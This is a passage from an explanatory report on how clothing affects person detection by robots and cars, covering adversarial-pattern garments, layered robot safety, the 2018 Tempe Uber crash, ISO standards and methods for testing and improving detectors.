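Some newer clothing targets person detection, even when its publicity mentions faces. Cap_able, an Italian company, sells knitted trousers, hoodies and dresses with adversarial patterns. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* presents them as a way to fool facial recognition, but reports that the company tests them with YOLO, which it describes as software for detecting people and objects. A face recognition program might still identify someone YOLO misses.

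### An artist's shirt

The best-known recent example is a shirt with blurred green and pink shapes by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert. In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) presents it as a response to the video surveillance software being introduced at Kottbusser Tor, a square in Berlin. According to a longer project text with the same title, he repeatedly adjusted the pattern and tested it on YOLO until the "person" score fell below the threshold. The research groups used the same basic principle.

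A reporter tried the shirt for 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. When he stood in front of a camera, the software drew a green box around him labelled "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he pulled it away.

This demonstration shows that the shirt can make one detector miss one person in one setting, but not how often it works when someone wears it. Holding up a shirt also hides part of the body, so an ordinary shirt might have had some effect too.

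According to PetaPixel, Weckert told the design magazine Dezeen that the colours produce strong responses in the network's early layers, while the overlapping shapes break up the body's outline. This explanation is plausible and resembles the suggestion that reflective strips break up a pedestrian's outline. But the demonstration did not test the colours and shapes separately, and PetaPixel gives no success rate.

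Some coverage claimed much more than the evidence supported. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* states that AI video systems cannot detect the shirt. Weckert does not claim that it defeats every surveillance system, according to Asianet Newsable's *German Designer's ‘Digital Camouflage’ Shirt That Makes Humans Invisible To AI, CCTVs*. NDTV adds that he does not intend it as a tool for evading the police or becoming completely anonymous, but wants people to question whether machines should automatically analyse everyone in a public space.

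Measuring how well the shirt works would require several people to walk the same routes in front of the same camera, each wearing in turn the shirt, a plain shirt and an equally colourful shirt with a random pattern. The testers would have to report the detector, its threshold and the share of frames in which it missed the wearer of each shirt. They should also test a detector that Weckert did not use to develop the pattern. Even then, the result might not apply to Kottbusser Tor because, according to the project text, the public cannot test such surveillance systems.

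## What happens when a robot fails to recognise a person?

In most cases the robot still stops or steers around the person, because it can detect an obstacle without identifying it. Failing to recognise someone becomes dangerous when the robot takes precautions only around things it has labelled as people, or when its software needs that label to predict where the person will go.

### Layers of protection

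A typical mobile robot in a warehouse or factory can have four layers of protection, and only one of them depends on recognition.

| Layer | What it responds to | Must it recognise a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-rated scanner | Anything large enough inside its zone | No |
| Obstacle avoidance | Any shape in the depth or lidar data | No |
| Limits on speed and contact force | The robot's own speed, or the force of a contact | No |
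| Person detection | Shapes that match the learned pattern of a person | Yes |

A safety-rated sensor is certified to a stated reliability for preventing injury. On a mobile robot it is typically a two-dimensional lidar about 20 centimetres above the floor, and the robot stops when it detects anything in a set zone. Fismen (2025) points out in *A beginner's guide to safe human-robot collaboration* that such a scanner won't detect objects 10 centimetres above the floor, or anything that hangs from the ceiling or sticks out from a shelf. Her company makes a competing sensor, but the limitation follows from the scanner measuring at only one height. It detects the shins of someone standing, but could miss the hand of someone sitting on the floor.

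DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, shows how engineers can keep people safe without recognising them. The relevant sensor standards define body detection by a test object, at most 200 millimetres in diameter. The engineers then assume that whatever enters the zone could be a person walking towards the machine, and place the edge of the zone far enough away:

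separation distance = walking speed × response time + reach of an arm + allowances

For a fixed industrial robot with a sensor above it, DGUV uses a walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second and a response time of 0.3 seconds:

1,600 × 0.3 + 850 + 50 + 200 = 1,580 millimetres

The 850 millimetres allow for an outstretched arm, which could reach through the edge of the zone before the sensor reacts. The 50 allow for measurement error, and the 200 for the size of object the sensor can reliably detect. A finer sensor, which detects objects 55 millimetres across, typically picks up the upper arm, so only the forearm and hand can get through unnoticed, and the distance falls to 973 millimetres. The calculation does not take account of a person's face, hat or body outline.

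Clothing can still affect these sensors. DGUV notes that an object's shape and reflectivity can affect whether a sensor detects it, and includes an extra allowance for measurement errors near a retroreflector. Engineers can add that allowance when they set up the zone, but the carmakers in the night-time tests apparently did not foresee the effect of reflective strips.

Obstacle avoidance uses depth cameras or lidar to steer the robot around whatever is in its way. It usually reacts earlier and more smoothly than the safety scanner, but lacks the scanner's certified reliability.

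Limits on speed and force reduce the harm if the other layers fail, because a slower robot is less dangerous whether or not it has recognised the person it bumps into. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, explains that robots with "power and force limiting" usually work without a safety fence, so contact with people can occur. The energy of a collision rises with the square of the robot's speed. A 50-kilogram robot carries 4 joules at 0.4 metres per second and 56 joules at 1.5 metres per second.

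### How much room does a robot need to stop?

Suppose a mobile robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. These assumed figures keep the arithmetic simple.

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.20 metres

A robot that treats everything as a static object can wait until an obstacle is 1.20 metres away before it reacts. That works for a pillar. But the robot needs 1.3 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.08 metres in that time. A robot that expects the person to keep walking therefore has to react at

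1.20 + 2.08 = 3.28 metres

If the robot reacts 1.20 metres from the person and the person doesn't notice it, they collide about 0.4 seconds later, while the robot is still moving at almost 1.4 metres per second.

| Robot's speed | Robot's own stopping distance | Distance the person walks meanwhile | Room needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.17 m | 0.91 m | 1.08 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.20 m | 2.08 m | 3.28 m |

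The safest rule is to treat every object as a person who might start walking, but this makes the robot slow. With a wall two metres ahead, the robot in this example would have to slow down to about 0.9 metres per second, even though the wall cannot move towards it. Person detection lets the robot keep the longer distance only from people, so if it fails to detect someone, it keeps only the shorter distance it would keep from a wall.

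A robot that fails to recognise a person can partly compensate by tracking movement. If its software measures an object approaching at 1.6 metres per second, it can allow for that speed whether the object is a person or a trolley. But someone standing still has no speed to measure, so the robot can anticipate that they may step into its path only if it recognises them as a person.

Safety engineers have begun to account for robots that move. BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024*, the British edition of the standard on separation distances, adds a calculation for mobile machines when nobody knows which direction a person will approach from.

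### When safety depends on recognition

Cars cannot use the warehouse scanner's simple rule, because they would keep braking for signs, bins and parked vehicles beside the road. If camera-based emergency braking fails to recognise a pedestrian, there may be nothing else to stop the car. The clothing tests described earlier therefore matter more for cars than for a slow robot with a safety scanner.

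A robot may also keep a wider distance from people than from furniture. Jafari and colleagues used a method called the social force model, which calculates the robot's movement from imaginary pushes and pulls:

total force = pushes away from people + pushes away from walls and other boundaries + pull towards the destination

The robot uses separate formulas for the push from people and the push from walls. Suppose an engineer sets them so that the robot passes people at 0.8 metres and walls at 0.2 metres. If the detector misses the woman in the apartment corridor but obstacle avoidance still registers her as part of the surroundings, the robot passes her at 0.2 metres. It does not touch her, but it may well frighten her.

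Jafari and colleagues call avoiding collisions objective safety, and feeling safe subjective safety. In their experiments, people felt more comfortable when the push also depended on the time to collision. They felt even more comfortable when a human operator controlled the robot remotely, possibly because it moved more smoothly. A robot that detects everyone correctly may therefore still make people uneasy.

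Designers of home robots have to decide what the software should do when it detects nobody. A robot might use a camera to tell whether anyone is in the kitchen, moving its arm slowly near people and quickly when the room is empty. If a resident in a bulky dressing gown crouches beside a cupboard and the detector misses her, the software treats the kitchen as empty and the arm speeds up next to her head.

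A safer design keeps the arm moving slowly until a sensor that responds to any object confirms that the space around the arm is clear. Failing to recognise a person then cannot make the arm speed up. The robot would also slow down for chairs and shopping bags, so it would take longer to unload a dishwasher.

### The crash in Tempe

The best-documented case of a machine detecting a person but failing to recognise her is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road with street lighting. The car was a modified Volvo with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

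In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed a timeline of what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
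| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors were working, and the software tracked the woman until the crash. But it never labelled her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted that she would walk into the car's path. The bicycle at her side may explain some of the changes in how the software labelled her.

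The label changes did so much damage because the software was programmed to stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path each time its label changed. Suppose an object is 6.0, 5.3 and then 4.6 metres to the left of a car's lane at half-second intervals. It is moving towards the lane at 1.4 metres per second and will reach it in about 3.3 seconds. The software cannot calculate the object's speed from the last position alone.

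The software also used each object's label to make assumptions about how the object would move. It expected vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane to travel along it, and treated objects labelled "other" as static. It did not assign a destination to pedestrians away from a crossing, but it could predict that they would cross if it had continuously labelled them as pedestrians and measured their speed. Briefly labelling the woman correctly might therefore not have saved her.

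The car had enough room to stop. It was travelling at about 72 kilometres per hour, or 20 metres per second, and was still about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but had to build up the braking gradually. Within those limits, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop.

The software placed the woman in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from her, judging by the recorded speeds. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The software was supposed to check the hazard during the delay while the operator took control, but it did not alert the operator.

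After the delay, the software calculated that braking within its limits could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had not designed it to brake as hard as possible just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 63 kilometres per hour. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared over the last 22 metres would have reduced the speed to below 30 kilometres per hour.

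Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. The equivalent in a warehouse robot would be disconnecting the safety scanner and relying on the navigation software.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause. It found that she had been looking at her phone instead, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Contributing factors included Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

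Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only soften a collision. It also made Volvo's safety systems available while its own software was driving. These changes make a wrong label less dangerous without requiring the software to recognise people more accurately.

### Mistaking one person for another

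A robot that identifies the wrong person can cause harm without touching anyone. Its scanner and speed limits do not prevent this harm, because the robot may move safely towards the wrong person. No published study appears to have measured how often robots make this mistake or what harm follows, so the examples here are hypothetical.

A robot that follows the wrong person may just carry a traveller's suitcase to the wrong platform. The consequences are worse if someone depends on the robot for their safety. Suppose a home robot watches for falls by following an older man from room to room. A visitor in a similar cardigan goes into the kitchen, and the robot follows her. If the man then falls in the living room, the robot doesn't see it and raises no alarm.

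A robot that fails to recognise its owner is mostly an annoyance if it refuses to hand over a parcel it is guarding, but it could be dangerous if it ignores an order to stop. Designers can avoid that danger by letting anyone stop the robot, by voice or with a button. A stranger could then interrupt its work, but that is usually less harmful than leaving the owner unable to stop it.

A robot that obeys a stranger can enable theft, or worse if it can unlock a door or show live pictures from inside a home. Loosening the limit for face matches to avoid refusals makes this error more likely, and may not help the owner. In the earlier example, the numbers for Ana's face in a scarf were slightly closer to Ben's stored numbers than to her own, so raising the limit to 0.8 would make the robot accept her as Ben.

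Stricter identity checks make more sense for riskier commands. A robot could come when anyone calls, require a face match before it reads out messages, and require both a face match and a code before it opens the front door. A draft of a new safety standard for service robots has separate clauses on protection against unauthorised use and on managing access privileges (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2024).

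### What the standards require

Three ISO standards cover most of the robots discussed here, but only one of them has been published in its new form.

| Standard | Robots covered | Status on ISO's pages |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots, away from the public | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots outside industry and medicine | Final draft awaiting formal approval in June 2026 |
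| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial robots, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access | Committee draft under review in June 2026 |

*EN ISO 10218-2:2025*, CEN's European edition of the second part of ISO 10218, approaches human detection through clauses on sensitive protective equipment, minimum distances, "speed and separation monitoring" and "power and force limiting". With speed and separation monitoring, a robot slows down or stops as someone approaches. A sensor can trigger this response without a camera program that distinguishes people from objects.

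The revision also makes the safety functions more explicit. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the first part now requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with a few in the 2011 edition. SICK, which makes safety scanners, says in *More safety for humans and machines* that the second part sets the required reliability of each function according to its risk, whereas the old edition often required the same level throughout.

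Neither part covers the corridor robot. ISO (2025) excludes service robots and consumer products from both parts, along with the hazards of mounting a robot arm on a moving platform.

ISO 13482 is the closest matching standard. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and the revision that will replace it uses the broader term "service robots". The 2024 draft applies to robots that travel at up to 20 kilometres per hour, and has separate clauses on collisions, physical contact, and autonomous decisions and actions. It also gives examples of a safeguarded space and a braking distance test. It excludes toys, medical devices and some self-driving cargo carriers, so some delivery robots may come under a different standard.

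The draft refers designers to the same sensor standards and separation distances that factories use, but requires them to consider whether the figures suit the people who will use the robot, especially children and older people. A running child can easily exceed the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, and someone who moves slowly may be unable to step out of the way.

The most basic protection is to cut a robot's power when someone enters its zone. A wheeled robot can do this, but a robot that has to balance itself, as many humanoids do, falls over without power. If it is 1.7 metres tall, it could hit someone more than a metre and a half away, even if it was standing still when the power was cut. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, notes in a report on humanoid standards that most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable without active control.

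ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap in industry. It covers robots that must actively balance, whether on legs, wheels or anything else, but only in industrial environments. For use elsewhere, ISO points to ISO 13482, the service-robot standard, which would therefore cover a humanoid in a home. Its 2024 draft has clauses on instability during travel and after a collision.

Carole Franklin, who leads standards development at the American trade association A3, expects the ISO standard for self-balancing robots to be published around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's report *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026). Until then, companies that put these robots in factories have no finished ISO standard written for the machines. Franklin adds that standards are not laws, though customers and regulators can make certification necessary in practice.

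## What makes person detection withstand changes in appearance?

No single remedy makes person detection withstand every change in appearance. The most promising remedies use a cue that the change doesn't affect, such as movement, or make the robot act cautiously when its detector may have missed someone. Researchers have tested them mainly on people whose bodies are hidden, unfamiliar streets and odd postures, so it is uncertain how well they work against hats, masks and costumes.

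### More varied training data

If a detector fails because its training images show too few people with an unusual appearance, its developers can add more such images or, if they have none, alter the images they already have. A method called GridMask blanks out a regular grid of squares in each training image, and another, Hide-and-Seek, blanks out several separate patches. When a patch covers someone's head, the network can reduce its error only by relying more on the rest of the body.

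Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) tried this remedy and two others in *Occlusion for Free*, while designing a low-cost robot that has only a camera. One of the others gives the detector an estimate of the distance to each point, which a separate network computes from the same colour image. The other adds an attention step meant to give more weight to the visible parts of a person. They trained and tested 81 versions of their detectors on two collections of street photographs, KITTI and CityPersons. The table shows how some of the remedies changed average precision, in percentage points, on new images from the same collection.

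| Remedy | Collection | All pedestrians | Hardest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank squares (GridMask) | KITTI | +0.9 | +4.1 |
| Blank patches (Hide-and-Seek) | CityPersons | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Estimated distances | KITTI | −2.3 | −1.2 |
| Extra attention | KITTI | −3.0 | −5.5 |

The blank squares helped with the hardest cases in the KITTI dataset, but blank patches made almost no difference in CityPersons. The attention result comes from a single run with a smaller detector, so it is weak evidence about attention in general.

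The researchers then labelled 1,290 pedestrians in 350 street images from Lagos, Nigeria. A detector trained on KITTI, which shows German roads, had an average precision of 88.1 percent on KITTI's own test images and 44.8 percent on the Lagos images. GridMask didn't help in Lagos. Average precision with it was 41.5 percent, but the result varied so much between training runs that the drop may be due to chance.

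The choice of training collection mattered far more. A detector trained on CityPersons reached 73.6 percent on the same Lagos images, slightly more than the 71.5 percent it reached on CityPersons itself. It learned from 2,432 images, fewer than half as many as the KITTI detector, so the number of images can't explain its advantage. Onyenweaku and colleagues caution that the two collections also differ in their cameras, their labels and the density of people. The result doesn't measure the effect of clothing, because a German road and a Lagos street differ in many other ways too.

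Blanking out part of a picture also imitates a hat poorly, because it doesn't add a crown or brim to the outline. Developers probably need pictures of people wearing brims, hoods and reflective strips to teach a detector about them.

### Checking two distances against each other

A robot can also act more safely if it detects when its view of someone is poor. Onyenweaku and colleagues devised a check that compares two estimates of how far away a person is, and it needs no extra training or labels.

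The first estimate comes from the height of the detector's box, because people look smaller when they are farther away:

distance = focal length in pixels × assumed height of a person ÷ height of the box in pixels

The second distance estimate comes from a network that estimates the distance to every point in the image. The software takes the nearest point inside the box. If nothing stands in front of the person, that point is on their body and the two estimates roughly agree. If a parked car hides their legs, the nearest point is on the car, but the box still covers the whole person because the detector has learned to estimate the full extent of partly hidden people.

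In one street image, two methods of estimating distance gave 10.5 and 10.7 metres for a fully visible pedestrian. For a partly hidden one, the estimate was 20.8 metres from the height of the box and 13.6 metres, about a third less, from the nearest surface.

The software can multiply the height of the box by the nearest distance, so it doesn't need the focal length or the person's height. The invented figures below are based on a focal length of 800 pixels and a person 1.83 metres tall.

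| Situation | Height of box | Nearest surface | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 5 metres away | 293 pixels | 5 metres | 1,465 |
| Person 10 metres away | 146 pixels | 10 metres | 1,460 |
| Person 10 metres away, behind a trolley at 6 metres | 146 pixels | 6 metres | 876 |

The product is almost the same for a visible person at any distance, but it falls when something stands in front of them. A robot could respond to a low product by slowing down or allowing for more uncertainty about where the person is.

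The researchers tested the check on pairs of pedestrians, one fully visible and one heavily hidden. The hidden pedestrian had the lower product in about 91 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. For partly hidden pedestrians, the figure was about 78 percent. The check worked about equally well among pedestrians at similar distances, so distance alone does not explain the result.

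The check has serious limits for a robot. It works only on people the detector has found, and the detector missed 27 percent of those who were largely hidden. It is also slow, taking about 6.3 seconds per image on a laptop without a graphics processor, almost all of it to estimate distances. In a recording from the researchers' robot, whose camera was less than 20 centimetres above the road, a version of the check did no better than flagging the smallest boxes.

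The check would also miss most changes in clothing. A scarf is hardly any closer to the camera than the face behind it. Even a bag held half a metre in front of someone ten metres away lowers the product by only about 5 percent, which is less than the typical variation caused by differences in people's height. A tall hat could raise the product if the detector includes it in the box. A hat that adds 20 centimetres to a person 175 centimetres tall raises it by 11 percent, which makes an object in front of the wearer slightly harder to notice.

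### Finding a hand without a person

A different check can warn of people the main detector has missed. Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, trained a second detector to find eight kinds of body part: heads, torsos, hands, feet, and the upper and lower parts of arms and legs. Like the check against printed faces, their monitor compares boxes from two sources. If a body part lies mostly outside every "person" box, the monitor warns that the main detector may have missed someone.

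Suppose the part detector draws a 400-pixel box around a hand, and only 40 of those pixels lie inside the nearest "person" box. The overlap is 10 percent, so a monitor that requires at least 50 percent raises a warning.

The researchers tested the idea on 11,691 photographs with three main detectors. For comparison, they also used a second ordinary person detector as the monitor. In a third version, a single network learned to find both people and parts. The table shows how often each monitor gave a warning on images with a missed person.

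| Main detector | Second person detector | Separate part detector | One network for people and parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 10% | 44% | 52% |
| YOLOX | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3% | 42% | 52% |

A second person detector added little, probably because it had learned the same patterns and failed on the same people. Detecting body parts worked much better. Between 77 and 85 percent of the warnings based on them were correct, so a robot that slowed down at each one would seldom do so unnecessarily.

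The single network also raised false alarms, marking a person who wasn't there, in 36 to 46 percent fewer images than detectors trained only on whole people. The monitors were poor at catching the false alarms that remained.

This approach suits hats and masks, because they leave the hands, arms and feet in view. It could also help with a resident who crouches beside a cupboard in a bulky dressing gown, if a hand or foot shows. An inflatable dinosaur costume or a cardboard box covers nearly every body part. Even in ordinary photographs, the monitor gave no warning in about half of the images with a missed person. The tests also left out people whose bounding boxes were smaller than about 34 by 67 pixels, so they don't show how well the monitor works at long range.

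### Heat, radio waves and laser light

Other sensors can be less affected by a change of clothes. A thermal camera makes a warm body stand out at night, whatever colour the person is wearing. But Ono (2025) points out in *HitoMi-Cam* that many systems with thermal and colour cameras feed both images to a convolutional network, which still relies on a person's shape. An umbrella or a costume could therefore mislead it, as it misleads an ordinary detector. A thick coat also holds in heat, so its surface may be barely warmer than the air, and on a hot day a sunlit wall can be as warm as skin.

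Radar can measure movement within the body. Radio waves that bounce off a moving object return at a slightly different frequency:

frequency shift = 2 × speed × transmitted frequency ÷ speed of light

Many car radars transmit at about 77 gigahertz. At that frequency, a torso approaching at 1.2 metres per second shifts the frequency of the reflected signal by about 616 hertz, and a foot swinging forward at 3 metres per second shifts it by about 1,540 hertz. A walking person therefore returns a changing mixture of shifts, while a rolling trolley returns mostly one. Software can use this difference to tell them apart, and thin, dry cloth hides little of it. But metallised fabric reflects radio waves, and someone standing still produces almost no shift. A car with radar also may not use it this way. In ADAC's tests, cars with radar also had trouble detecting people in reflective workwear.

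Printed patterns don't affect lidar's distance measurements, but a lidar detector trained on examples of people can still fail when people look different from those examples. In *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR*, Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala (2026) mounted a lidar almost three metres above a factory-style workspace and tested detectors developed for use on cars. From above, a person is mainly a head and shoulders, a very different shape from a pedestrian seen from the road.

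Before any training on the new view, a detector called SECOND found 52 percent of the people within five metres. After further training on 29 labelled scans of three people, it found 85 percent in a test with ten other people, and its average precision rose from 47 to 84 percent. A second detector, VoxelNeXt, reached an average precision of 97 percent within one metre.

A small amount of data from the robot's own workplace can therefore help a lot, but the weakest of the five detectors still found only 8 percent of people after the same training. The test was also lenient, requiring an overlap of only 0.1, and it did not compare different clothes or the kinds of hat that trouble overhead depth cameras.

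### Detecting clothes by their material

HitoMi-Cam, a prototype that Ono built at the camera maker Fujifilm, detects clothes instead of bodies. It has four small lenses with filters that pass blue, green and red light and a band near 735 nanometres, at the edge of human vision. Common fibres such as cotton, polyester and wool reflect near-infrared light in characteristic ways. A very small neural network uses the four brightness values at each pixel to classify it as clothing or not. The software then draws a box around each connected patch of clothing pixels.

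The network classifies each pixel separately, so it doesn't matter whether the wearer is standing, curled up or upside down. It also needs little enough computation to run on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, where HitoMi-Cam processed 23 images a second. On the same computer, the smallest version of the YOLOv5 detector processed about 5 images a second, and the largest took nearly three seconds per image.

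Ono compared their average precision in three settings.

| Scene | HitoMi-Cam | Smallest YOLOv5 | Largest YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in ordinary postures | 34.0% | 86.4% | 97.8% |
| One person in fast motion and extreme postures | 95.7% | 76.2% | 97.6% |
| Simulated search and rescue | 93.5% | 50.6% | 53.6% |

The rescue result is less impressive than it looks because those scenes contained clothes laid on the ground with no people in them, and a person detector should ignore empty clothes. The fairer comparison is the test of a person in extreme postures, where HitoMi-Cam beat the smallest YOLOv5 and came close to the largest. Ono himself was the only subject in that test. He also chose the network from 42 training attempts, so another attempt might do worse.

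HitoMi-Cam did badly in everyday scenes. It often detected only a shirt or only a pair of trousers, and merged people who stood close together into one box. In a separate test in outdoor light, it detected 71 of 84 types of garment, even though its network was trained on all 84.

A hat or mask would hardly affect HitoMi-Cam, since the rest of the outfit stays in view. Because the method doesn't rely on outline, it might also cope with costumes made of ordinary cloth. It would probably miss someone in very little clothing, or in clothes that reflect light much as the background does. Mud and water can also change how fabric reflects light, and Ono has not verified the method at night or indoors. It would not detect two Marines under a cardboard box. In the lobby example, it could mark the coat on its stand as a person with a score of 1.0, the only score it gives. Ono therefore proposes using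 it alongside ordinary detectors, perhaps to flag places for a second check.

### Detecting movement

A robot can notice a person by detecting movement, without recognising a body or clothes. *Robust Dynamic Object Detection in Cluttered Indoor Scenes via Learned Spatiotemporal Cues* (Rached, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system that does this with lidar alone.

STORM divides the room into cubes 20 centimetres wide and records how long each has been empty or occupied. Once a cube has been empty for long enough, STORM counts it as free space, so anything that later appears there must have moved in. This method would detect a cardboard box sliding across a yard as easily as a walking guard.

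The method often fails when someone walks close to furniture. The lidar may measure only a few points on a person behind a table, and the software may discard them as noise. STORM therefore adds a neural network that compares three successive scans, covering 0.3 seconds, and marks the parts of the floor where something is moving. If the first method loses an object, STORM can use the network's marks to keep tracking it.

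Rached and colleagues tested STORM in a room ten metres square, which they gradually filled with tables and foam pillars while one to three people walked around. They compared it with Dynablox, an earlier lidar system based on the same free-space rule, and with LV-DOT, the system for indoor robots that groups distance measurements into clusters and adds a camera detector. They used two measures:

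precision = correct marks ÷ all marks

recall = people correctly marked ÷ people present = 1 − miss rate

In the figures below, a mark counted as correct if it was within 25 centimetres of the person's true position. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Obstacles in the room | LV-DOT | Dynablox | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96%, 74% | 100%, 90% | 98%, 96% |
| 16 | 51%, 12% | 100%, 56% | 100%, 68% |
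| 31 | 61%, 11% | 100%, 43% | 100%, 55% |

STORM found more people than the other methods tested at every level of clutter, with almost no false alarms. But with 31 obstacles, its miss rate was still 45 percent. Most of LV-DOT's failures occurred because it grouped points before checking for movement, so it merged a person walking beside a pillar with the pillar.

The best evidence that STORM does not depend on human appearance comes from a test in which the moving object was a small drone, something the network had never trained on. In an empty room, STORM's recall was 74 percent, compared with 36 percent for Dynablox. LV-DOT never detected the drone, which was too small for its filters and not among its camera detector's classes.

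All the walkers wore hard hats with six balls glued on top, which the researchers used to measure the walkers' true positions. The test therefore can't show whether the hats affected detection, though there is little reason to expect this with a rule based on free space.

STORM's main weakness is with people who are standing still or moving slowly. Someone waiting for a lift doesn't move into free space, and the network does better with fast objects than with slow ones. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second covers 36 centimetres in the network's 0.3-second window, but someone shuffling at 0.2 metres per second covers only 6 centimetres. The lidar in these tests also stood still in the middle of the room, whereas software on a moving robot must separate the robot's motion from other people's. STORM reports only that something is moving, so the robot would still need person detection to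 treat a resident differently from a trolley.

Movement and appearance therefore work best together, but the benefit depends on whether they fail at the same time. Suppose a camera detector misses 10 percent of people and a movement detector misses 20 percent. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same person only 2 percent of the time. If the same table hides people from both, that figure could rise to 10 percent, in which case the movement detector would add nothing. A costume affects the camera detector but not the free-space rule, so combining them should help more with unusual clothes than with clutter.

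### How many trials does a test need?

A robot that passes a test without missing anyone may still have a high miss rate if the test was short. If every encounter is independent, then

chance of no misses in n encounters = (1 − miss rate)ⁿ

With a true miss rate of 1 percent, the chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss is just under 5 percent. A tester who sees no misses in about 300 encounters can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 percent. Each miss makes the test longer:

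| Misses seen | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The track tests of clothing were far smaller. In AAA's study, the Toyota avoided the dummy wearing reflective workwear in all five night runs. By the same calculation, those five successes show only that its failure rate in that test was below 45 percent.

Like neighbouring video frames, repeated encounters with the same wearer are not independent. Suppose 20 people each walk past the robot 15 times. If a hat always hides certain wearers and never hides others, the 300 encounters provide only 20 independent cases, and a perfect result shows only that the hat hides fewer than 14 percent of wearers.

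Finding a small difference between two outfits takes even more work. Suppose a hat doubles the miss rate from 1 to 2 percent. Testers counting misses would need about 2,300 encounters with the hat and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. They can detect the hat's effect much sooner by comparing confidence scores. If the hat lowers scores by 0.05 on average, and the change varies by about the same amount from one matched pair of images to the next, roughly ten pairs would be enough.

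### What a fair test would vary

The same people should walk the same routes in every outfit. The test could include these variations:

| What changes | Versions |
|---|---|
| Headgear | None, cap, wide-brimmed hat, hood, hard hat |
| Face | Bare, mask, scarf with sunglasses |
| Clothes | Everyday, all black, warning vest, full reflective workwear, bulky costume |
| Carried object | None, backpack, umbrella, large box |

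These make 5 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 300 outfits. Testing each one in 300 encounters would take 90,000 encounters, too many to do on foot, even without varying the light, the background, or the wearer's height, skin tone and posture. But testing one item at a time would miss combinations in which several changes that are harmless alone cause a failure together. A practical plan would use recorded or simulated images to find the outfits with the lowest scores, then test the worst of them with a real robot.

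For each encounter, the testers should record separately whether the robot found a face, named the right person, detected a person and changed its motion in time, because a mask may interfere with only the first two. They should also set the threshold in advance and count false alarms.

### Which test programmes vary clothing?

Motoring and insurance organisations have tested the effect of clothing in separate studies. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) examined two questions, one of which was the effect of high-visibility clothing. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering research, said in a statement quoted by AASHTO Journal that further refinement and testing are needed because the results were mixed. IIHS also varied its test dummy's clothing, and its president, David Harkey, said that some carmakers need to adjust their systems. ADAC and the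 Canadian engineers did similar work.

Euro NCAP's regular safety ratings now test for more variation, but not in clothing. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (Palao, Schram and colleagues) explains that the organisation wants to reward systems that work under realistic variation as well as in ideal test conditions. The 2026 tests therefore add "robustness layers", which make the standard scenarios more complex. For frontal collisions, the headings in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) are speed, starting position, clutter, obstruction and glare.

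A clothing layer would fit this scheme easily, because testers could repeat an existing scenario with the same dummy wearing a reflective suit or carrying an umbrella. It would also give carmakers a reason to train their systems for more than the standard outfit. Euro NCAP could choose the clothes from a large wardrobe and announce them only after the test, to keep carmakers from just adding a second standard outfit to their training data.
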